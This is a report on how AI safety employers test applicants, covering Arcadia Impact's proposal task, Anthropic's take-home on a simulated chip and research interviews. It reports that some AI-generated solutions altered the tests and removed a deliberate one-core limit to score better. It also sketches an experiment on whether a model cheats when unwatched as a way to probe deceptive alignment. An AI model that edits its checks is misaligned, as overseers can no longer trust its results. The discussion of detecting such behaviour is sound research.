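The tests described so far select people who assess evidence, give out grants or run operations. Arcadia Impact's alignment team, in London, designed a test for alignment researchers. The team works closely with the UK AI Security Institute and was hiring seven researchers at once. Draganov and Robertson, who helped build it, describe the process in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026).

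The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal within four hours. Applicants explained a gap in current AI safety research, how they would approach it, and how they would share the results. The team marked the proposals anonymously with a scoring guide.

Applicants wrote a proposal and did not have to run an experiment. Andrew Draganov, who leads the team's research, thinks writing a proposal is close to what the work looks like now that researchers have coding agents such as Claude Code. The task covers skills that alignment employers say they want, including choosing a question, making a workable plan and writing clearly. It doesn't show whether the plan would have worked on real data.

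Draganov considers the test and the references the two most informative parts of the process. He believes the team would have judged raw research ability about as well with only those two. The interviews mainly helped the team decide who would fit in.

He may well be right, but the researchers had only just started when he and Robertson wrote this, so there was no research to compare the scores with. The team had also used the test to form its opinion of who was able, so that opinion was bound to agree with the scores. Results from the first year won't settle the question either, because seven people are too few. If the true correlation between scores and performance were 0.33, a sample of seven could easily show anything from -0.56 to 0.87 by chance.

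The test cost about $10,000 for all 50 candidates, which is cheap compared with a researcher's salary. It also took 200 hours of applicants' time, mostly from people who were not hired.

### Ability or familiarity?

Arcadia's task may have the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's grant test. Someone who has followed AI safety for years can name a gap in the research within minutes, and may already have a proposal half worked out. An equally able physicist who is new to the field would spend much of the four hours learning what others have done.

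A short timed test favors candidates who already know the field. That is reasonable for a team that needs results within months. But if a newcomer could catch up in three months, an employer relying on the test may reject someone who would be the better researcher for years afterwards. Employers could reduce this problem by giving all candidates the same background reading, but they would then learn less about what candidates already know.

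BlueDot Impact did something like this when it hired an AI safety strategist. It published a document explaining that neither it nor the field had a solid plan for making advanced AI go well, and describing how it meant to build one. BlueDot planned to start from a list of risks, look for ways to address each one, and then choose a small set of measures that would handle all the major risks. Candidates could read this document, which linked to further material, before starting the timed test. They then received the task in an automated email and wrote notes on part of the strategy.

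A candidate who has never thought about BlueDot's approach can prepare for an hour and start on more equal terms with those who have. BlueDot told candidates they didn't need to read all the links it provided, but anxious candidates may do so anyway, and this unpaid preparation favours people with more free time. BlueDot has not published figures on how well the test worked.

The table compares five tests. A dash means that the employer's account does not give the information.

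| Employer and job | Task | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, research analyst, third test | Evaluate a possible grant | About 12 hours, by one applicant's account | $800, by the same account |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, research analyst | Two research assignments | 2 hours for one, no limit for the other | Paid, amount not given |
| Giving What We Can, research communicator | — | About 2 hours | — |
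| Arcadia Impact, alignment researcher | Write a research proposal | 4 hours | About $200 |
| BlueDot Impact, AI safety strategist | Write notes on part of a safety strategy | Timed, length not published | Paid on request |

### What tests cost applicants

People who want to work in a small field apply to many employers, so even four-hour tests add up. The pseudonymous post *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes applying for 20 positions in a year and getting no offers. The hours listed total almost 300, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work, and most of them went on work tests. Four of the 20 employers paid for some of that time.

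Muehlhauser suspected this applicant was a bit of an outlier, and the author agreed. Others in the discussion reported smaller totals. One had logged about 101 hours on specific applications in 2018. Another had spent about 70 hours, plus a 60-hour paid trial at the organization that eventually hired them. People with painful stories are more likely to tell them, so none of these totals is a good guide to the average.

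*Thank You For Your Time*, a 2024 study of people looking for jobs in effective altruism, has a wider sample, though its participants were also volunteers. Of 91 people who answered a survey, only 5 named a lack of time as a barrier, while 13 mentioned competition. But in 19 follow-up interviews, some participants said they couldn't take time away from work or family for tests and trials. One person had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply for jobs only while at work.

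Employers mainly respond to this problem by paying applicants. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy paid for its remote tests so that people without savings could take part. One applicant had received $300 for the notes and $800 for the 12-hour test that followed. GiveWell pays at a rate equivalent to the job's salary, but only in a lump sum at the end of the hiring process, so the money is little help with rent in the meantime. Payment also doesn't give parents with full-time jobs more free time to take the tests.

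Rejected candidates also learn little from the experience. GiveWell doesn't give individual feedback, with a few exceptions for finalists, but it sometimes tells everyone the most common reasons for rejection. An applicant who fails five tests may not know whether the problem was the same each time.

Muehlhauser had feared that such a demanding process would drive good people away, and was reassured when fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. That figure leaves out people who read about the process and never applied. Some withdrawals are also useful, because candidates learn that they dislike the work before they take the job. The 80,000 Hours guide describes how its writer once started a five-hour editing test for another organization, felt a growing dread after an hour, and gave up after realizing that they disliked editing academic writing.

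*On failing to get EA jobs*, written in 2024 after a series of rejections, suggests that employers put the shortest tasks first, which could save applicants a lot of time. Giving What We Can used a few short questions to cut its pool to 24 before a two-hour test, so the test took about 48 hours of applicants' time instead of 290. For some operations jobs in 2026, GiveWell instead set a two-hour test straight after the application form. This gives people with weak CVs a chance to show what they can do, but it asks for two hours from many people who have little chance of getting a job.

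### Are long tests worth the time?

In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, an "ask me anything" session from July 2025, a professional with 15 years' experience complained about a seven-hour paid test. For someone with a job and a family, that means two free evenings or a whole weekend day, and the test had made this person much less keen to apply. The professional cited Schmidt and Hunter's old estimates, in which work samples only slightly outperform structured interviews, and asked why employers put so much more effort into the tests.

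This question matters more under the newer estimates, which put structured interviews ahead of work tests. Work tests do have practical advantages over interviews, but a test doesn't need to last seven hours to have them. Staff can mark tests without knowing who wrote them, and can test 50 people without arranging a meeting with each one.

Evan Vandermeer, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, agreed that seven hours is a lot and that employers should keep asking whether a test could be shorter. But he thought the right length depends on the job. Two hours may be enough for some jobs, while for others a longer test might keep adding useful information for up to seven or eight hours. He said managers at Open Philanthropy found longer tests very valuable and would otherwise have dropped them.

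Test theory gives a rough idea of what the extra hours buy. Suppose each score is part skill and part luck, and that ρ is the test's reliability, meaning the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions. If an employer makes the test k times as long by adding more of the same kind of task, the luck partly averages out. The correlation with job performance rises from r to

r′ = r / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

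Here ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill, and 1 − ρ is the share that comes from luck. The variance from skill stays the same, while the variance from luck is divided by k.

If a two-hour test has a correlation of 0.33 and an assumed reliability of 0.6, extending it to eight hours raises the correlation to 0.39. An employer that hires the top scorer of 50 could then expect someone at about the 81st percentile of applicants instead of the 77th, but the 50 applicants would spend another 300 hours in total. Extending the test helps more when the test is less reliable. If the reliability were only 0.4, the correlation would rise to 0.44.

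Vandermeer's argument still holds despite this calculation if a longer test measures something that a short one can't. Evaluating a grant from start to finish may take a whole day, and eight hours of small exercises would not show who can do it. Managers' approval of long tests is weak evidence for this, because managers only see how the people they hired perform. An employer could check more directly by marking the first two hours' work separately. If the same people would have passed on that work alone, the remaining hours added little.

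Open Philanthropy had begun to shorten its process by then. Phil Zealley, who leads its recruiting, said in the same discussion that candidates complained mainly about the length and the lack of feedback, and that the organization was replacing two tests with one where it could. He also asked to hear from anyone the process had discouraged from applying, since such information is very hard to get. Tests at the organization, since renamed Coefficient Giving, can still be long. In its *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), Zealley gives five hours as an example of a test's length and says marking a full round might take a week.

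### Keeping the task secret

Draganov will share Arcadia's test and scoring guide privately with people who want to use them for hiring, but he won't publish them. If another employer set the same task and some applicants had months to prepare, the scores would no longer show who does well in four hours. A reader had hoped to see a real problem and how the team graded it, so that outsiders could find out whether they were suited to the work. Keeping the test private makes that harder, and people who have taken a test can still tell their friends about it.

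An employer could write a new task for every round, but it would lose the years of refinement and the clear idea of what to expect that made the GiveWell tests good. Coefficient Giving accepts some of the risk and sometimes uses the same test from year to year, but it recommends that people wait about a year before reapplying for the same job and may give repeat candidates a different assessment. BlueDot publishes the background and hides the question, which seems a good compromise because a new question about the same material takes less work than a new test. Leaks should also matter less for open-ended tasks than for tasks with one right answer, although someone who saw a leaked proposal task could still spend four weeks on work meant to take four hours.

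Reusing results would save even more time than reusing tests. In 2018, Open Philanthropy let at least one applicant submit work from an earlier GiveWell application instead of repeating it, and Coefficient Giving sometimes lets people skip a stage because of an earlier test. A participant in the recruiters' discussion proposed a yearly standard test that many organizations could share. It would have to cover skills they all need, such as clear reasoning, so it would probably be fair but only loosely related to any one job, like the GiveWell tests in 2018. A bad day would also hurt an applicant's chances with every employer that used the test.

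### What a few hours leave out

A proposal shows what a candidate would do first. Much of the skill in research comes later, in deciding whether to fix, change or abandon an experiment that has failed. A four-hour test doesn't include that decision, and an eight-hour test wouldn't either. Open Philanthropy gave analysts three tests and an interview, but usually couldn't tell which of them would be a good fit until about two months into their trial.

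Markers also have to guess how a proposal would have turned out. They can see whether a plan is clear and feasible, but they rely on their own research taste to judge whether the question was worth asking. A high mark may partly mean that the candidate and the marker like the same ideas. An unusual proposal that would have worked might score badly, and the marker would never find out because nobody carries out the rejected proposals. MATS has since tried to test research taste directly, and its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyzes the scores.

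A short test gives better evidence about skills that show in the finished text. If a candidate cannot explain a research gap in plain language after four hours, or writes a plan that would not answer its own question, the employer has reason to doubt the candidate's skills. That reason is stronger if the candidate knew the background and understood the instructions, so it is worth having outsiders try the test before applicants take it.

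## What do coding and machine-learning tests show?

Coding tests are easy to mark and fairly objective because an employer can run a candidate's code, check its output and measure how fast it runs. An employer can't test a research proposal this way. The weakness of coding tests is that AI systems now write code very well, especially the short, clearly specified programs that fit into a test.

### Four kinds of test

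The cheapest option is a coding screen that software marks, such as the ones CodeSignal sells. Candidates write short programs, and the software runs each one on a set of inputs and counts the correct outputs. According to IGotAnOffer, which sells interview preparation, applicants for software engineering jobs at Anthropic take a 90-minute CodeSignal test before their first call with a recruiter. A screen like this measures how quickly and accurately someone programs when the task is clear, but in research engineering the hard part is often working out what to build. CodeSignal scores also did not predict the ratings that fellows in one safety research programme later received.

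FAR.AI gives a 72-minute programming assessment to applicants for both research engineer and research scientist jobs. Candidates can show that they write correct code at a reasonable speed, but they have little time to train a model, interpret the result and change the experiment. Because FAR.AI can look for those skills in later stages, the assessment only needs to identify people who would struggle with the programming.

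In a live coding interview, the candidate programs while an interviewer watches and asks questions. The interviewer learns why the candidate chose an approach and what they do when it fails, which can't be learned from an automatic score. But the interview lasts an hour or less, which leaves little time to understand a large existing program, and some good programmers do badly when someone is watching. IGotAnOffer reports that live coding is one of four or five rounds at Anthropic, with others on system design and past projects.

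In other tests, candidates write or repair a small piece of machine-learning code. For example, a language model may be meant to predict each word from the words before it, but a bug also gives it the next word as input. The program runs normally, and the model's prediction error falls almost to zero. A good engineer knows that no model predicts text this well and looks for the bug instead of reporting a breakthrough. This kind of test comes closest to the daily work of an alignment team, where a bug often produces a plausible wrong number and no error message. The test is still easier than that work because the candidate knows there is a bug to find.

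A machine-learning test also excludes people who could learn the subject on the job. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff joined with no machine-learning experience. It also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in those interviews. Anthropic's engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering, so who gets hired for similar work may depend partly on which test they take.

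Take-home tests let candidates work for several hours with their own tools and nobody watching. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one such test, including how its own AI models twice made it useless.

### A test on an imaginary chip

Anthropic's performance engineers make its AI models train and run faster on the available chips. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, describes the history of its take-home test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had secured more chips than its few performance engineers could handle. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the company could interview. He spent two weeks designing the test to find the best of them.

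Hume wanted the task to resemble the job, to need no specialist knowledge, and to be fun. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because those leave too much to luck. He also included more than even a strong candidate could do in the four hours allowed, so that scores would spread out. Candidates could use AI tools, although Anthropic normally asks people to complete take-homes without them. Hume reasoned that a long problem would be hard for AI to finish alone, so candidates would still have to contribute.

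Candidates write a program for a fictional accelerator, a chip specialized for AI calculations. Hume wrote a simulator of the chip and gave it features similar to those of Google's TPUs. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the program needs to finish a fixed calculation, and lower is better.

Most of the possible speed-up comes from two features of the chip. Its vector operations do the same thing to eight numbers at once. It can also carry out many operations in the same cycle, if the programmer has packed them into one instruction and none depends on another's result. According to trirpi, a programmer who works on code for AI chips, the version that Anthropic later released allows up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 vector operations, 2 loads from main memory, 2 stores to it and 1 operation that controls the program's flow in each cycle.

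Suppose a program has to add 5 to each of 64 numbers in memory. Each number needs a load, an addition and a store. With one operation per cycle, this takes 64 × 3 = 192 cycles. (The example ignores the few steps needed to set up addresses and constants.)

Vector operations handle eight numbers at a time, so the 64 numbers become eight groups, A to H. The program now needs 8 × 3 = 24 operations, or 24 cycles. Packing reduces this further, because the chip can load one pair of groups while it adds to the previous pair and stores the pair before that:

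| Cycle | Load | Add 5 | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | | |
| 2 | C, D | A, B | |
| 3 | E, F | C, D | A, B |
| 4 | G, H | E, F | C, D |
| 5 | | G, H | E, F |
| 6 | | | G, H |

The program finishes in 6 cycles, 32 times faster than at the start. No other order could be faster, because loading eight groups at two per cycle takes four cycles, and the last pair then needs one cycle for the addition and one for the store.

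The real task is harder because each step depends on the one before. The program sends 256 numbers down a branching tree with 2,047 nodes, each holding a value. At every node, it mixes the number with the node's value, scrambles the result, and goes left if the outcome is even and right if it is odd. It does this 16 times for each number, returning to the top after the bottom level. The program can't determine which value to load next until it finishes the current step, so it has to fill the waiting time with work on other numbers.

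sambhavg's *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) describes one untimed attempt and shows how many cycles each improvement saved. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles. Vector operations and packing reduced this to 2,107. Loading took up almost all of the remaining time, since 256 × 16 = 4,096 node values at two per cycle take 2,048 cycles. But the top levels of the tree contain only a few nodes, so a program can load those values once and choose among them by calculation. Doing this for the top four levels, along with some reordering, brought the count to 1,548. Moving some vector work to idle arithmetic units later saved 258 cycles, and the final program took 1,218.

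A candidate who gets far with this task has shown that they can understand an unfamiliar system, find what is slowing it down, and keep improving a program that already works.

### How Claude overtook two versions

The first version worked for more than a year. But by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every candidate's four-hour result.

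Hume made the second version by finding where Opus 4 began to struggle and having candidates start from there. Their starting program ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the original starting program. He also added features to the chip and cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates were taking weeks to find four free hours. Doing well on the new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging.

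The test remained useful for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. The model then stopped at what looked like a hard limit on memory speed, as most people do. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best result any candidate had achieved in that time. That candidate had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

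Anthropic then released the old test for anyone to try without a time limit. The table combines Anthropic's published results with later ones from the investment firm Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes an unofficial leaderboard on the firm's website.

| Who or what solved it | Conditions | Cycles | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
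| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in 2 hours | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, with extra computing | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
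| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, improved setup | 1,363 | Hume |
| One programmer | No time limit | 1,218 | sambhavg |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

Paradigm's figures come from single runs, and the setups differed, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between Fable 5 and everything else is large. Before Fable 5's run, sambhavg had estimated that the arithmetic alone would take at least 1,092 cycles, assuming a particular way of doing it. Fable 5 finished in 999, so it must have found a way to do less arithmetic. Solutions posted online by then may have helped it, if they were in its training data.

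In January 2026, the best human solution was still well ahead of every Claude result. Anthropic won't reveal that solution's cycle count, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

Some impressive results were invalid. Anthropic (2026) warns in the notes to its released test that this was true of every first-day solution below 1,300 cycles, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In one example, a model splits the work across several processor cores, sees no improvement, then treats the simulator's one-core limit as a bug and removes it, although Anthropic had disabled the other cores on purpose. Anyone who submits such a program has failed to check what their AI system did, which would be a serious fault in a research engineer.

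### Puzzles that AI had not seen

Hume didn't want to ban AI from the next version. A ban would be hard to enforce, and he thought people who still contributed to real work done with AI should be able to show that in a test. He also rejected requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. People spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be so far ahead that their best strategy might be to let it work without them.

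Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, which involved rearranging a grid of numbers without causing congestion in the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to block the shortcut, but the model still solved it once he gave it more time to think. He later thought the problem was a poor choice, because engineers have struggled with similar ones on many kinds of chips and Claude had probably learned from their work.

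For the third version of the test, Hume drew on Zachtronics puzzle games, in which players write programs under unusually tight restrictions. Candidates get a tiny instruction set and try to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. Hume provides no debugging tools, so candidates also have to decide whether building some is worth their time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, which was medium-hard, and colleagues who knew the problems less well than Hume could still beat the model on the full set.

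Later models seem to have no public results on version three. The progress from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 on the old test is a reason to doubt that the new puzzles are still too hard for models. Hume wondered how long they would stay too hard.

### Does the take-home find good engineers?

Hume believes the test identifies strong engineers. One of the first candidates scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. Hume reports that scores on version three of the test correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues outscored every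 candidate.

This evidence is anecdotal. Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and successful hires are easier to remember than high scorers who turned out to be ordinary. It is encouraging that scores agree with candidates' past work, but an employer could have looked at that work directly. With dozens of hires, Anthropic probably has enough data to estimate roughly how well the test predicts performance, but most safety nonprofits do not.

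The test also selects performance engineers, whose work has an obvious measure of success. If two programs give the same answer, the faster one is usually better. An alignment researcher might spend a month testing whether a model conceals its intentions, and a cycle count doesn't measure how good that experiment was. Some skills carry over, such as understanding an unfamiliar system and building tools to inspect it. The test doesn't assess how well a candidate chooses a research question or interprets an ambiguous result.

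### A manager who dropped coding interviews

In October 2026, another Anthropic manager gave up on coding interviews altogether. Rieseberg (2026) writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that small coding challenges used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He thinks they no longer are, because Claude does them better than people do and his most effective engineers succeed whether or not they are good at them. He has seen fairly new engineers overtake colleagues who are probably better programmers.

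The decision covers only Rieseberg's own team, and applicants to other teams will probably still have to write code. He has led engineering on products such as the Claude Code desktop app, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). He has not settled on a replacement, and for now he looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show qualities such as taste and empathy.

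Coding challenges may still be useful even though Claude is better at them than people. Ability tests predict job performance to some extent, even though they consist of puzzles that nobody solves at work. Similarly, interviewers might learn something about how candidates think from code they write without AI.

Rieseberg's observation about his own engineers is more direct evidence, but range restriction affects it. If his team had hired the top half of applicants purely by interview score, and scores correlated at 0.3 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among his engineers would be only about 0.19. A manager could easily miss a relation that weak. Teams also hire mediocre programmers mainly when something else about them is impressive, which makes programming skill look less important among hires than among applicants. Rieseberg may be right that the job has changed, but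 his experience would look much the same if the interviews still predicted performance.

His conclusion is also less convincing for research teams. A research engineer who can't read code critically is a bigger risk than a product engineer who can't, because an experiment has no users to complain about its faults, and the team may publish the wrong result.

Dropping the test also leaves an employer with vaguer criteria. In *A proposal*, Seldo (2026) objects that people who hire for "hunger" and "taste" don't know what those words mean, and suspects that "hunger" is code for youth. Rieseberg says, though, that by "junior" he means engineers without status or power. Still, Hume's take-home test gave unknown graduates a way to prove themselves, while portfolio reviews favour people who have had time to build a portfolio.

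Many employers have kept their skills tests but tried to stop candidates from using AI on them. In an October survey of 1,500 employers by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, cited by TechSpot, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test in the initial application. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions.

### Realistic or hard for AI?

Hume regrets that version three no longer resembles the job, but he concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Realistic tasks are easier for AI models because the models learn from existing work and have probably seen more examples of common engineering tasks than of unusual ones. The work that remains for Anthropic's performance engineers includes difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking that those systems work correctly. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a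 lot of time or shared background knowledge.

If puzzles mostly measure general reasoning, they should predict job performance about as well as ability tests, which validity research finds somewhat less predictive than work samples. When every candidate can pass a realistic test by handing it to Claude, the scores no longer reflect the candidates, so their correlation with job performance is near zero. Puzzles are therefore a better choice than a realistic take-home test that AI can complete. A realistic test in a supervised room may be better still if the employer thinks skill without AI matters in the job.

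The same problem probably affects simpler tests. Opus 4.5 took less than an hour to pass a take-home test that Anthropic had designed to be hard for AI. If candidates take a 72-minute programming assessment like FAR.AI's unsupervised, a current coding agent could probably do most of it for them.

Tests also become less resistant to AI over time. An employer needs perhaps a year to judge whether a test accurately predicted a new hire's performance on the job, but the second version of Anthropic's test lasted only several months. An employer that keeps replacing its test may never find out whether any version worked. Repeated redesigns are also easier for large companies than for a nonprofit that hires three engineers a year.

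Longer tasks might help for a while. OpenAI ran an open machine-learning contest called Parameter Golf, partly to find talent. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the contest revealed "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". Short tests rarely reveal these qualities. But AI agents made it harder to review and credit entries, and OpenAI had to reproduce every record-breaking entry.

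A more promising approach is to let candidates use AI and assess how they use it. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied to Rieseberg that she learns more about candidates' coding skills by watching them work with coding agents. Seldo proposes giving each candidate one AI system that plays a customer and another that writes the code, to see who works out what the customer needs. An alignment team could adapt this by giving candidates an agent's finished experiment, with a flaw that makes the result look better than it is, and asking whether they would publish it. This would closely resemble the job, since researchers increasingly check AI's work.

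Such a test would need a careful scoring guide, because candidates could reasonably disagree about which flaws matter. It would also become useless once AI systems could reliably find the flaws, but the job would have changed by then too.

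## What can interviews reveal about research judgement?

Interviews seem well suited to assessing research judgement because an employer can change the problem halfway through, object to a candidate's plan, or ask why they didn't try something simpler. An employer can't do this with a written proposal, and a program that passes its tests is weak evidence of how its author would react to a puzzling result. But a good conversation about research is hard to score, and interviewers may mainly get a sense of whether they would enjoy working with the candidate.

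### Three kinds of research interview

Safety interviews differ between employers and often between teams at the same employer. But Yong and Joseph say the questions fall into three main groups, in a guide for candidates they published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Yong is a machine-learning researcher who took part in the Astra Fellowship, and Joseph manages research programmes at Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. They write from experience and did not survey employers.

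In a research brainstorm, the candidate thinks aloud about a vague, open-ended problem that may have no correct answer. The interviewer watches how the candidate breaks the problem into parts and decides what to leave out. According to Yong and Joseph, strong candidates say how they understand the question, work out what they need to know first, propose a concrete first step and admit what they are unsure about. Weak candidates recite the right concepts without showing their own thinking.

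Other questions are about research taste, such as which alignment problems are most neglected or what the candidate would work on after joining the team. The interviewer argues back, and candidates should hold their position when an objection is poor and change their mind when it is good. Yong and Joseph think the interviewer is often assessing whether candidates can tell the difference on the spot. They add that the interviewer may also be checking whether the candidate's interests match the team's. That is useful to know, but it isn't a measure of good judgement, since a candidate who thinks the team's main project is a mistake might be right.

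In the third kind of interview, the interviewer asks about a project the candidate has already done, including its design decisions, assumptions and surprising results, what the candidate would do differently, and which experiment should come next. The answers can reveal how much of the project was the candidate's own work, which a list of publications can't. A candidate who made the decisions can usually explain which alternatives they rejected and why, while one who followed instructions may know only what the team did.

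### Marking a brainstorm

One of Yong and Joseph's sample questions is "How would you design an evaluation to detect deceptive alignment?" A deceptively aligned model only appears to share its developers' goals. It behaves well in training and testing because that helps it pursue some other goal later, so an ordinary test of good behaviour won't catch it.

A weak candidate might define the term correctly and list methods that researchers use, without saying what they would measure or what result would change their mind. They might suggest looking inside the model for signs of deception, reading its reasoning, giving it staged opportunities to misbehave, and comparing how it behaves in testing and in real use. They might add that a clever model could notice the test.

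A strong candidate might begin by narrowing the question to whether a model breaks rules on purpose when it thinks nobody is watching, leaving out rules it breaks by mistake. They might then ask whether they can read the model's reasoning or only see its actions. For a first experiment, they might give the model a programming task in which it could raise its score by editing the tests, which the instructions forbid. In half of the runs, a note in the files says that staff review all changes, and in the other half it says that nobody reviews them.

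Suppose the model cheats in 4 of 200 runs (2%) with review and 18 of 200 (9%) without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a thousand. But the note about review may have just reminded the model of the rule, so the candidate adds a third version that repeats the rule and doesn't mention review. If cheating falls to 2% there too, the reminder probably explains the gap. If it stays near 9%, the model seems to respond to being watched. Even that wouldn't prove deceptive alignment, because the model could have learned from human writing that people behave better under supervision, without having a hidden goal.

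An employer could mark both answers with a guide like this one, which turns Yong and Joseph's four signs of a strong answer into a scale:

| Part of the answer | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Doesn't define the problem | Gives a standard definition | Says which behaviour would count and which wouldn't |
| What to find out first | Asks nothing | Names something unknown | Explains how the answer would change the design |
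| First step | Names methods only | Describes an experiment with nothing to compare it with | Describes an experiment, a comparison and what each result would mean |
| Uncertainty | Mentions none | Mentions a general limitation | Names a specific way the result could mislead, and a check for it |

The weak answer scores 2 out of 8, with one point for the definition and one for mentioning that the model might notice the test. The strong answer scores 7. It loses a point because the candidate asked about access to the model's reasoning but didn't explain what difference it would make.

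The interviewer can then ask every candidate what they would conclude if the model never cheated in any version. A candidate who concludes that the model is safe has missed the main difficulty, which is that the model may have recognized every version as a test. A stronger candidate would point this out and might propose running the experiment on a second model that researchers have deliberately trained to cheat when unwatched. If the experiment doesn't catch the second model cheating, a clean result for the first is very weak evidence that it is safe.

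### How much structure is possible?

Structured interviews predict job performance about twice as well as unstructured ones on average. The commentary site The State of AI attributes nearly all of this advantage to standardization, which ideally includes having more than one rater. A team can standardize much of a brainstorm by giving every candidate the same problem, the same page of background and the same follow-up questions, and by trying the problem on its own staff to collect sample answers for the scoring guide. Interviewers should write down their scores before they discuss the candidate, because otherwise the most confident person may decide for everyone.

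A second rater helps more when interviewers often disagree. If two interviewers' scores for the same answers correlate at 0.5, averaging them raises the correlation with job performance by about 15%. The formula is the same one used to predict the effect of doubling a test's length, with a second rater in place of the extra questions. If the scores correlate at 0.9, the gain is under 3%, and the second interviewer could probably spend the hour better.

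Open-ended research discussion is hard to script and score because good candidates raise ideas that the guide's author didn't expect. One might spend half the interview arguing that "deceptive alignment" covers two separate problems and that the team should study only one of them. That argument could be very useful to the team, but it earns at most two points for interpretation, and the planned follow-up may no longer make sense. Sticking to the script would keep the scores easier to compare, but the team would learn less about an unusual candidate. A reasonable compromise is to score the scripted part first, then talk freely for ten minutes and record anything remarkable separately.

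Questions about taste are harder to standardize, since each candidate defends a different idea and the interviewer has to invent objections on the spot. Some candidates will therefore face harder objections than others. An employer could avoid this by asking everyone to defend the same short research proposal against one sound and one unsound objection, both prepared in advance. This would show whether candidates can tell a sound objection from an unsound one, but not which questions they would choose to work on. Interviews about past projects are probably the easiest to structure, because interviewers can ask about rejected alternatives and next experiments for almost any project.

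Candidates can also learn what interviewers want to hear. Yong and Joseph advise them to ask the recruiter how to prepare, talk to people who have been through the process, and practise with a human instead of an AI. They point out that research managers at fellowships often know how particular organizations run their interviews. A public guide like theirs gives outsiders some of the same help. But anyone who has read it can open an answer with "My interpretation of the question is...", so a scoring guide should give points only for the interpretation itself.

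Arcadia Impact's alignment team relied on its work test and references to judge ability, and found its interviews useful mostly for judging fit. This is one team's opinion after one hiring round, and it doesn't show that interviews can't measure ability. If the team interviewed mainly people who had already done well on the test, those candidates would have differed less in ability, making the differences hard to notice. An informal conversation would also probably reveal more about fit than a scored brainstorm would.

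### Anthropic's culture interview

Some employers devote a whole interview to fit and values. Anthropic has interviewed candidates about culture since it was founded, according to its president, Daniela Amodei. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that every candidate now has this interview, whatever the job, with an employee nominated to conduct it. Candidates have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

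One applicant, speaking anonymously to Axios, recalled being asked more bluntly how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee, also unnamed, said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees told Mills that the interviews didn't originally include the stock question, but anonymous posts on the workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

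Bloomberg Businessweek's 2026 account focuses on how personal the interview gets. Its reporter Jo Constantz told Bloomberg's television channel that candidates used to describing work projects don't always expect so much introspection. Interviewers ask candidates about decisions they have made and how they felt about them, and some compared the experience to therapy. Constantz had also heard that the company wants people who think differently and push back. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes the Businessweek article, adds that candidates who fail this interview have almost no chance of getting the job.

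Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (roughly, "Anthropic bans AI in interviews and tests values in an unusual culture interview", 2026) reports that the culture interviewer can come from any department and can veto any candidate, even one who passed every technical round. It also reports that well-reasoned criticism of Anthropic improves a candidate's score considerably, and that candidates who talk only about product-level risks, and not about what AI could do to humanity as a whole, rarely pass.

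Google DeepMind's safety team also screens for mission alignment, but it publishes the beliefs about AGI that its members share, so candidates who disagree can find out before applying. It also looks for people enthusiastic about its approach, which favours producing evidence over advocacy. It asks applicants whose CVs show no work on extreme risks to explain why they want to start now.

### Why screen for mission alignment?

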